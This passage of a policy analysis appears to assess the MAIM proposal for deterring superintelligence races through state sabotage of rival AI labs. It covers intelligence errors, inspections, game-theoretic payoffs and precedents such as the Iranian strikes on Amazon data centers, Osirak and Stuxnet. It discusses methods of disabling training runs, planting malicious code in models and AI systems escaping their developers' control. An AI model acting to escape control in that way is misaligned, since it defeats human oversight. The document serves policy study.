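A clear red line is useless if a lab can cross it and reach superintelligence before anyone reacts. Abecassis thinks this is plausible, and says that waiting until a lab deploys AI systems capable of a recursion leaves almost no margin for error. Jason Ross Arnold makes the same criticism in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a fast takeoff, in which AI would leap ahead within minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time.

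Whether months are enough time for sabotage depends on how quickly a rival can act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that state B's spies notice a recursion after 30 days, its leaders take another 45 to agree on a response, and a cyberattack takes 15 to carry out. B then needs 90 days, which leaves nine months to spare if the recursion takes a year, but none if it takes three months. If B had already broken into the lab's network and settled its plans, it might need only 20 days, but that would still be too slow to stop a recursion that takes two weeks.

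B may also have to strike before the recursion ends. Michael Mazarr, of the American research organization RAND, and his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued in an early critique of MAIM that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the strike. Mazarr repeats the point in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. A lab could block cyberattacks even earlier by using its improving systems to secure its network.

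A very slow recursion would cause a different problem for MAIM. Delaney points out that if progress is slow enough for China to keep up, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage, and China would have no reason to sabotage anything. Mazarr expects something like this, because he thinks superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, in some fields long before others, and that many of its benefits will take years to turn into usable products or weapons.

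A short lag can still become a large gap if research accelerates. A reader defending MAIM made this argument in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, replying to their observation that China was only about six months behind the United States. If American research suddenly ran 20 times as fast, six months would bring as much progress as ten years at the old pace.

MAIM therefore fits best if a recursion takes months or a few years. That is a reasonable expectation, since experiments and chips would limit the pace. But no lab has publicly reported a full recursion, so a government could not rely on the estimate, and a cautious one would want to act earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the red line may have to be set earlier, and say that inspections could help enforce it. How well that would work depends on what rivals can see.

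### Spying on a rival's labs

Arnold argues that governments watch the wrong things. They can count chips and data centers, but new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed for considerably less than American companies spent on frontier models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 surprised them, according to reporting that Arnold cites.

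The number of labs makes monitoring harder. Arnold counts at least a dozen in the United States developing frontier models, some with several sites. Spying could itself raise tensions, because a foreign agent who checks how close a lab is to superintelligence can also steal the lab's methods. A government that feared sabotage would also have good reason to spread false reports that its labs were behind.

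A government may miss a real recursion or attack a harmless project. In Arnold's example of the second error, China buys large numbers of advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and American officials mistake this for a rush toward superintelligence.

Such mistakes would be common even with good intelligence, because most data centers are harmless. Suppose A has 100 large data centers, one of which is running a recursion. B's analysts can identify a real recursion 90% of the time, and they wrongly suspect only 5% of the harmless sites. On average, they would suspect about five harmless sites and 0.9 dangerous ones, so a suspected site would have about a 15% chance of being the right one. To be right more often than wrong, the analysts would have to cut their false alarm rate below 0.9%. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever analysts are looking for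 something rare.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, not of MAIM in particular. They argue that without agreed limits on sabotage, frightened governments might act earlier and more violently, and a country with weak AI companies, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war. They are right that MAIM does not create the poor visibility. But it encourages governments to treat sabotage as a normal response to a suspected project, which makes intelligence errors more dangerous. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

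Arnold also claims, less convincingly, that each side would feel pressure to attack first. A nuclear first strike may destroy the weapons the victim would use to retaliate. Disabling a data center leaves the victim's hackers and missiles intact, as the reader who defended MAIM pointed out, so attacking first gives much less protection against retaliation.

### Inspections demanded under threat

Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they do not have to depend on spies. Abecassis objects that this is circular. State B wants to inspect state A's data centers because it cannot tell whether A has crossed the red line. But that means A has little reason to fear sabotage for crossing it, and so little reason to let the inspectors in.

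Abecassis sees one way to break the circle. B could threaten something other than the dangerous project, such as A's ordinary AI services or targets unrelated to AI. He says this seems unprecedented and notes that states have reason to resist blackmail.

In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja describe a gradual process. Rivals start with the espionage and sabotage they can already carry out. Both would rather see into each other's projects than race all-out, so they agree to inspections, which over time supplement the spying. The argument is not circular as long as one rival can see something of the other's project at the start.

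For example, B might be able to find every data center in A that uses more than 100 megawatts, without knowing what any of them computes. B could announce that it will disrupt any site of that size whose owner turns inspectors away. Satellites can show a site's size, and B will know of any refusal. The reader who defended MAIM suggested a similar threat against anyone who starts building a large underground data center, which B might detect long before the site trains anything.

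The circularity objection therefore fails logically, but the solution has a practical drawback. Nearly all the sites B threatens would be harmless, so A might doubt that B would really attack them and could fairly describe the demand as blackmail. Abecassis adds that information obtained under such pressure would need close checking. Inspections would be much easier to arrange if A also wanted them, either to inspect B in return or to avoid a mistaken attack.

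### Whether sabotage stops a project or delays it

Abecassis argues that most forms of sabotage would only slow a project. Developers monitor a model closely and save copies during training. If someone corrupts the model, the developers can go back to an earlier copy and lose only the work since then. Malware that destroys equipment may leave much of its target intact, as the Stuxnet worm did in Iran, and operators can switch off the power before it spreads to the rest. In two tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides progressed more slowly, but Abecassis had not yet seen even unrestricted attacks halt AI development.

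The RAND critics make the same argument about physical attacks. Mazarr writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a government can rebuild a data center or move the training elsewhere.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI is vulnerable because its sites are exposed, its security is lax and its chip supply is fragile. Delaney adds that China could hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim that it had, which might leave the US armed forces unable to trust their own AI. He also mentions that the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could set American AI back by years, but that would be a nuclear attack on the United States.

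Whether repeated delays amount to stopping a project depends on how often the saboteur can attack. Suppose a project needs 24 months of work, and B attacks every six months. The project finishes after 42 months if each attack destroys three months' work, and never finishes if each destroys six months' work. The company would also learn where its weaknesses were from the first few attacks, so later ones would probably do less damage. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better AI surveillance may make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible.

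A delay can still be valuable to the saboteur. If China were six months behind the leading American project, delaying that project by six months would let China catch up. But a government that expects only a delay may not be deterred. For this reason Abecassis thinks MAIM would have to rely on deterrence by punishment, with attacks on targets outside the project, which is much more likely to lead to a wider war. His objection holds for cyberattacks on a well-funded project with good backups, but it is weaker for a long interruption in the supply of chips, because backups cannot replace chips.

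### Whether a rival would dare

A government able to sabotage a project may still decide that the risk is too great. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the host can deter the saboteur. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review stated that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat as evidence that vague red lines work. If the threat does work, it should also discourage China from attacking American data centers, at least if Washington counts them as critical infrastructure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends making this kind of deterrence explicit by having the United States commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if another country attacks its AI infrastructure or steals a model. The United States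 would keep most of the details secret and publish a deliberately less specific version. It would then have to guess when China might attack, while China would have to guess how it would respond.

Missile strikes are an especially dangerous form of sabotage. Delaney notes that if China fired its long-range missiles at an American data center, the United States apparently could not rule out that they carried nuclear warheads.

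Rivals must also believe that they are in danger. Delaney thinks influential people in China are more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that policymakers will dismiss the idea as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. But if an intelligence explosion were evident, they might risk nuclear war, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis.

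According to Hendrycks and Khoja, governments do not need such alarm to begin, because intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology and military hackers prepare attacks on it even when little is at stake. They add that attitudes to stronger measures could change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

Their argument is convincing for espionage and minor cyberattacks, but much less so for missile strikes on a nuclear-armed state. This makes it hard for MAIM to meet both conditions at once, because the attacks that a rival would probably be willing to make are mostly ones that only delay a project, and a rival might not dare to make the attacks most likely to stop it. Blocking chip supplies is the main exception, because it can cause a long delay without an attack on the host's territory.

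### When racing still pays

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the chance of successful sabotage. State A can race to superintelligence or hold back. Winning would be worth 100 units to A, the project costs 20, and it is certain to succeed unless B sabotages it. If A holds back, so does B, and A neither gains nor loses. When sabotage has a probability *s* of ending the project, racing is worth on average

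100(1 − *s*) − 20

This is positive as long as *s* is below 80%. The first row of the table uses this formula, and each of the other rows changes one assumption. The entries show how much better racing is for A than holding back, so a negative number means A should hold back.

| Assumption | *s* = 20% | *s* = 50% | *s* = 80% | *s* = 95% | Racing stops paying at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage ends the project | 60 | 30 | 0 | −15 | 80% |
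| Sabotage only delays it, and A still gets half the gain | 70 | 55 | 40 | 32.5 | Never |
| Sabotage ends it, and B adds a penalty of 60 | 48 | 0 | −48 | −72 | 50% |
| Sabotage ends it, but B may win if A does not | 84 | 45 | 6 | −13.5 | 85% |

The second row shows why Abecassis stresses the difference between stopping a project and delaying it. If a delayed project is still worth 50 units, A should race even if sabotage is certain to succeed. In the third row, punishment makes deterrence much easier. B punishes A only if A's project fails, since B could hardly punish a state that already had superintelligence. The fourth row assumes that whenever A does not win, B has a 30% chance of winning, and that A loses 100 units if B wins. Fear of B winning then makes A harder to deter.

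A larger prize has the same effect. If winning were worth 1,000 units instead of 100, the sabotage in the first row would need a 98% chance of success. Abecassis makes this argument without numbers, saying that governments will accept a high risk of failure if they expect either to dominate the world or to lose everything.

The prize may be smaller than that. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that if nuclear deterrence survives the arrival of AGI, the winner of the race will not "rule the world". If it does not, everyone is in greater danger, whoever wins. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, presents MAIM as an example of hype about AI's effect on deterrence. A smaller prize would make A easier to deter but would also give B less reason to risk a conflict.

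Rehman and his RAND colleagues raised the separate problem that a state loses about as much by halting its AI program as by having a rival sabotage it, because it loses the program either way. If A in the example has already spent the 20 units, racing is worth 100(1 − *s*), which is positive unless sabotage is certain to succeed.

MAIM partly avoids this problem because its main threat is against a recursion, so A can give up the recursion and keep its ordinary AI business. Suppose the data center is worth 30 units in ordinary use and sabotage would destroy it. A then has something to lose, and racing stops being worthwhile once *s* reaches about 77%. The RAND objection is therefore strong against a threat to all frontier AI but weaker against one limited to recursions.

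Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM is useful even when a rival races anyway. The rival would have to spend money defending its data centers, leaving less for research. It might choose safer methods to avoid the worst attacks. If it ignored every warning, other states would know that its intentions were hostile. These benefits are real, but in all three cases the host state goes ahead with its superintelligence project, so they come from sabotage and warnings after deterrence has failed.

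### What formal models add

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would do better by cooperating but each has a reason not to. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in a single round the dominant outcome is for both countries to adopt a policy of sabotage. Instability grows when Root adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the possibility of preemptive strikes. Adding shared and accumulating dangers, such as misuse or AI that pursues its own goals, can create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

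The LessWrong essay *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues instead that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that neither side could improve on by changing its own choice alone.

Neither result would support MAIM. In Root's single round, sabotage is stable, but if deterrence worked, neither country would have to carry it out. The result looks more like the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, where both sides kept racing while damaging each other's projects.

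The danger of losing control could restrain a government more than sabotage would, and so lead to the self-interested moratorium that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes. In the example above, suppose A believed that a finished system had a 40% chance of escaping its control, and that A would lose 200 units if it did. Finishing the project would then be worth −20 units on average, even before subtracting the project's cost, and A would hold back without any threat from B. But if A thought that B would build the same system regardless, holding back would no longer protect A.

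### Governments that cannot see inside their own firms

Deterrence also needs a target that weighs potential gains against losses. Abecassis does not require perfect rationality, and notes that cautious leaders may hold back even when they would gain on average by racing. With a 50% chance of sabotage in the first row of the table, A would either gain 80 units or lose 20, and some governments would refuse that gamble. Others would accept much worse odds if they thought a rival was about to overtake them. Domestic politics could push either way. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that an American president who negotiated under a Chinese threat might look weak, but that opposition to war might push the United States into a settlement it should refuse.

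In the United States, private companies make many of the key decisions about AI, so a company rather than the government may decide whether to race. B's threat of sabotage affects the company directly, since it would lose its data center or its model if the sabotage succeeded. But most of the harm from sanctions or a war would fall on others, so a threat of wider punishment would affect the company's decision only if its own government intervened.

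The government cannot step in if it does not know what is happening. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants had to decide whether claims about AI capabilities were true. Some claims were implied by the timetable of a Chinese AI program, and others came from an American company asking for government support. Officials would have trouble judging a project even when the company told them about it, and a company that wanted to avoid attention could tell them much less.

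Abecassis raises the opposite possibility, that a government knows enough to intervene but lets its companies continue because it fears losing the race. Better information would not help in that case.

Delaney accepts that the United States is not a single decision-maker, but he expects its government to become more involved if China starts sabotaging American projects. That is plausible, but it means the first attack might come before the government had made any decision the threat could have influenced.

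The threat of sabotage can therefore only partly deter a government that cannot see what its firms are doing. B's threat may discourage the government from ordering a recursion or approving one that a company proposes, and it gives the government a reason to require reports from its labs. But the threat cannot make the government stop a recursion it does not know about. In that case B has to rely on the company's own fear of sabotage, or on the sabotage itself.

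### Delaney's estimate of 25%

Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months, and if both happen, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

Delaney says in the Substack version of the IAPS study that the 25% estimate is his own and that others disagree on many particulars. It is the probability of a fairly modest outcome, that the threat or use of sabotage will slow AI development by at least six months. It is not the probability that all of Abecassis's conditions hold, or that the standoff would stay stable for years. Because the estimate includes cases in which China attacks, the probability that the threat alone would work is lower than 25%.

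One reader of the study gave 90%, 95% and 70% for the same three steps, or about 60% overall, but was thinking mainly of cyberattacks and other mild sabotage. The same reader put the chance of China going as far as direct strikes at about 20%. Another reader thought China's leaders were much less likely to fear superintelligence than Delaney supposed. The estimates differ mostly because they rest on different guesses about how a few leaders would react to a situation no government has faced. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives no figure. It suggests that a standoff based on threats of sabotage may arise by default, but expresses considerable uncertainty about how likely or stable it would be.

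### What the critics would do instead

Abecassis would keep deterrence but move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Both are easier to observe than automated research, and rivals would have more time to respond. But states would give up or postpone some of the benefits of advanced AI. An earlier line would deal with most of his objections about monitoring and speed. It would not make the threat of a missile strike on a nuclear-armed host more believable, and rivals would have to threaten projects that were further from being dangerous.

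The RAND critics would instead make AI projects less vulnerable to attack. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to hide, disperse and defend their AI infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little. In his view, MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's ability to survive an attack and retaliate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient, so that the United States could deter conflict without disrupting its own progress.

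Hendrycks and Khoja think that a secretive race between well-defended projects would cause panic and uncontrolled escalation. Who is right depends largely on how AI develops. If progress is as gradual and uneven as Mazarr expects, neither side has much to fear from the other's defenses, and it makes sense to protect valuable data centers. If one lab could suddenly pull far ahead, those defenses would leave a rival unable to stop it without going to war. They would also make it harder for other countries to shut down a system that had escaped its developer's control.

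## What past attacks on data centers and nuclear sites show

Nobody has yet attacked a data center to stop a training run. The closest cases are Iran's 2026 strikes on Amazon data centers, which had nothing to do with training, and several attacks on nuclear programs, which had a similar aim to the AI proposals but very different targets.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers

After the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Before dawn on March 1, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A strike near a third AWS data center, in Bahrain, damaged it too. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026).

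Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, separate data centers that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so the usual backup plans did not work. Banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the region, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*.

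Some of the damage lasted for months. At the end of April, AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and expected repairs to take several months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). In September, AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in one of the UAE zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) also reports that the Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had restarted in other regions from backups or copies.

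The March strikes may not explain all of the trouble in Bahrain. Another drone reportedly hit an Amazon data center there on April 1, and in July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main hub in the country with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

An Iranian news agency said the aim of the Bahrain strike was to identify how data centers supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, says Iran was highly unlikely to have known whether American or Israeli forces were using them. It suggests Iran wanted to disrupt daily life and damage the Gulf states' reputation as safe places to invest. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers and What That Does* offers a simpler explanation. Iran launched thousands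 of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and the data centers may have been targets of opportunity because they are large and fragile and have no air defenses of their own.

The UAE could not have avoided these attacks by closing a lab or admitting inspectors, because Iran had set no limit on training. The strikes therefore provide little evidence about whether a threat would make a host state regulate its AI companies. They are much better evidence of how easily a data center can be disabled. Attackers can shut down the computers by hitting the cooling units and generators, which stand in the open. Brookings notes that reinforced buildings, underground sites, jamming and air defenses are expensive and may still fail against sustained swarms of cheap drones, or if an enemy attacks the power supply.

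### What the strikes cost the hosts

Amazon lost buildings and equipment but could serve many of its customers from other countries. The UAE faced the failure of its banking services and investors' doubts about the safety of its planned five-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the campus's capacity but had not signed a lease by September, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

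The Emirati government has responded mainly by protecting its data centers. Sources told Reuters that the government would probably spread the campus over several sites and was considering putting some of them underground or inside mountains (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). The new plans also include drone and missile interceptors. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

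Hendrycks and colleagues advise the opposite, leaving data centers open to sabotage. The UAE has good reason to ignore that advice, because the attacks it fears are unrelated to superintelligence and a host state cannot easily protect a site from one kind of attacker while leaving it exposed to another.

The threats have not made the UAE give up the project either. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map purporting to show the first part of the campus, which is near an air base used by American troops. Construction of that part was still under way in September, with changes to protect it from air attack.

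Brookings concludes that companies and their home governments cannot guarantee a data center's physical safety through any agreement with a host state. It also warns that the United States may have to make new commitments to defend frontier training clusters if they become concentrated abroad. Such a commitment would protect a small host from an enforcement strike, since anyone who attacked the site would risk a war with the United States. It could also discourage the host from shutting down an American company's project, because the host would rely on American protection.

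### Osirak

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, the reactor near Baghdad that Yudkowsky cited as a precedent for his policy. France had sold it to Iraq for research, and Israel believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Israel struck before anyone had loaded the fuel, partly because bombing a running reactor could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

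In Resolution 487, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The Council said Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under international inspection. Israel did not pay or admit inspectors, and the Council imposed no sanctions. The United States voted for the resolution and held up deliveries of fighter aircraft to Israel for about two months. A host state that suffered an unlawful attack on a data center might get no more than Iraq did.

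Iraq never replaced the Osirak reactor and instead began a secret program to enrich uranium, which means increasing the share of the type of uranium that can fuel a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack created a determined weapons program where none had existed. Enrichment was slower and technically harder, but by the Gulf War of 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. International inspectors had known about Osirak but missed most of the enrichment program.

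Defenders of the attack reply that Iraq might otherwise have had a nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Nobody can rule that out, but Iraq would have had to produce the plutonium in a reactor that French engineers and international inspectors visited regularly.

### Desert Fox and Stuxnet

In December 1998, the United States and Britain bombed about 100 targets in Iraq over four nights in Operation Desert Fox. Iraq had been obstructing UN weapons inspectors, and the two governments wanted to weaken its weapons programs and its ability to threaten its neighbors. American commanders estimated that the strikes had delayed Iraq's missile program by one to two years.

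The inspectors left just before the Desert Fox bombing, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. After the 2003 invasion, investigators learned that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991. Desert Fox punished Iraq for obstructing inspections, but it left other governments with even less information, which made it harder to correct their mistaken belief that the weapons programs had continued.

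Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Natanz in Iran without bombs or casualties. Centrifuges are fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The worm took over the equipment controlling them and changed their speed until some broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel.

David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Some American officials thought the wider sabotage campaign had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years, though outside experts doubted it. Iran also built up its own hacking forces, and in 2016 US prosecutors charged seven Iranians over cyberattacks on dozens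 of American financial institutions between 2011 and 2013.

Stuxnet is probably the best precedent for the milder forms of sabotage in MAIM. It delayed Iran's nuclear program somewhat without starting a war. But it did not persuade Iran to stop, and a few years later Iran had more centrifuges than before the attack.

### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran on June 13, 2025, with the stated aim of eliminating its nuclear and missile programs. The United States joined on June 21, attacking nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, notes that the three sites were declared and under international safeguards, and that neither attacker presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build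 a bomb.

Estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program differed widely and changed within days. An early American military intelligence report estimated a few months, while Israel's atomic energy commission said "many years". President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the program. On July 2 the Pentagon estimated one to two years, and its chief spokesperson said the delay was probably closer to two, as Flaherty and Luna (2025) reported in *Iran's nuclear program knocked back 'closer to 2 years,' Pentagon says*.

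Later estimates were more modest. According to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, US intelligence agencies thought before the strikes that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months if it tried, and afterward raised this to between nine months and a year. The strikes therefore added three to nine months. The estimate was the same in May 2026, after two months of a second war that focused on conventional military targets. It counts from when Iran decides to build a bomb, so it does not shrink simply as time passes.

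The delay may be longer than this, because Israel also killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists. Albright said the killings had made it much less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. But most of the material for a bomb may have survived. The IAEA cannot account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs after further enrichment.

Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and by November 2026 it still had not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. The consequences are clearest at Isfahan. On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant there. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but the bombing began that day. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report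 says* (2026).

Attention has since shifted to a deeply buried site called Pickaxe Mountain. Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has been testing bombs that might reach deeper than those it used in 2025. Gulf News' *Iran's new leader Mojtaba Khamenei seen as more hawkish on nuclear arms* (2026) reports that American intelligence considers Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, more willing than his father was to pursue nuclear arms. Iran denies wanting a bomb. The 2025 strikes are only one possible reason for the change, since Iran has also fought a second war and changed leaders.

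### Whether attacks delay programs or drive them underground

In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann examined attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They found that some attacks had delayed a nuclear program, but doubted that the conditions that allowed this would often recur. Kreps later worked on the certification plan for civilian AI.

Syria is probably the strongest example in favor of attacking. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor Syria was secretly building with North Korean help, and Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it. Syria had a single important site and depended on a foreign supplier. Iraq also lost its only large reactor in 1981, but it had enough money and scientists to try another method. Iran in 2025 had several sites, long experience building centrifuges, and a stock of enriched uranium it could move.

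A small state that rents land to a foreign AI developer looks more like Syria, because it could not rebuild a frontier project by itself, though the developer could take the project to another country. Like Iran, the United States and China have many sites and skilled people, and they are far stronger than Iran.

These cases could also discourage host states from admitting inspectors. Osirak and the three main Iranian sites were all under international inspection when they were attacked. A government could conclude that declaring a data center gives its enemies a target without protecting it. The safeguards in the MIRI drafts would not fully reassure that government, since one party may attack before the others have agreed that the evidence is good. If host states expected such attacks, they would have less reason to register their chips honestly.

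### How far the evidence carries over to AI

Iran had to make most of its centrifuges itself, while a company can buy chips or rent time on someone else's. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion, a large loss but small beside the $220 billion Amazon planned to spend in 2026, mostly on infrastructure. Brookings notes that training can take place almost anywhere, whereas a service that answers users' questions works better near them. A developer that lost its site would mainly struggle to find another cluster large enough, since few exist and their owners are usually using them.

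The chips may also survive. An attack on the cooling equipment is likely to kill fewer people than one on the computer halls, but it leaves the most valuable parts intact. Brookings describes H100s as small enough to smuggle, so their owner could move them to another building. An attacker who wanted a long delay would have to destroy the chips and stop the host from buying more. France eventually declined to rebuild Osirak, and a treaty's ban on selling chips to non-parties could similarly prevent a host outside the treaty from rebuilding a bombed data center.

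The parameters of a trained model are much easier to save from an attack than uranium is. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second line in about 27 minutes. Unlike Iran's uranium, a model can also be copied and kept in several countries at once. In the Gulf strikes, the customers who permanently lost data were those who had kept it in a single zone.

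Destroying a data center after training would therefore rarely destroy the model. It could still reduce how many copies the developer can run, because each copy needs chips. This reduction might matter a great deal if the danger came from thousands of copies doing research together, but much less if a single copy could design a weapon.

If an attack interrupts training, a developer that can restart from a saved copy loses only the work done since the last copy it kept elsewhere, plus the time it takes to find new chips. Suppose a developer sends a copy abroad every day during a 58-day run, and missiles destroy the data center on day 50. The developer loses at most a day's work. It needs eight or nine more days to finish on an equally large cluster, or 80 to 90 days if it can find only a tenth as many chips. The researchers would be unharmed and might not live in the host state.

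An attack before training starts would leave no partly trained model to recover. Israel struck Osirak at a similar stage, though for a different reason. But the attacker would also have the least evidence at that point of how the owner plans to use the site, since an empty data center may be intended for an unauthorized run or for ordinary cloud customers. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal to strike a cluster still under construction would avoid the problem of saved copies but make mistakes about the owner's purpose more likely.

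Unlike centrifuge plants, many data centers serve civilian users such as banks, shops and government offices as well as AI developers. RUSI points out that cloud companies do not publish lists of their clients and can move work between sites. A data center used only to train models would be a clearer target, but an attacker would still need reliable information that it had no other use, and the developer could rent part of the building to a civilian user such as a hospital.

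Losing inspectors may be more serious for AI than it was for nuclear programs in Iraq or Iran. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same, but Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement in AI training methods. At that rate, a hidden group of chips would become 4.7 times as useful over 17 months, the time between the June 2025 strikes and the IAEA's latest report on Iran. If a host state expelled inspectors after an attack, a data center that was too small to matter could be large enough to break the treaty's limit by the time they returned, even if the state added no chips.
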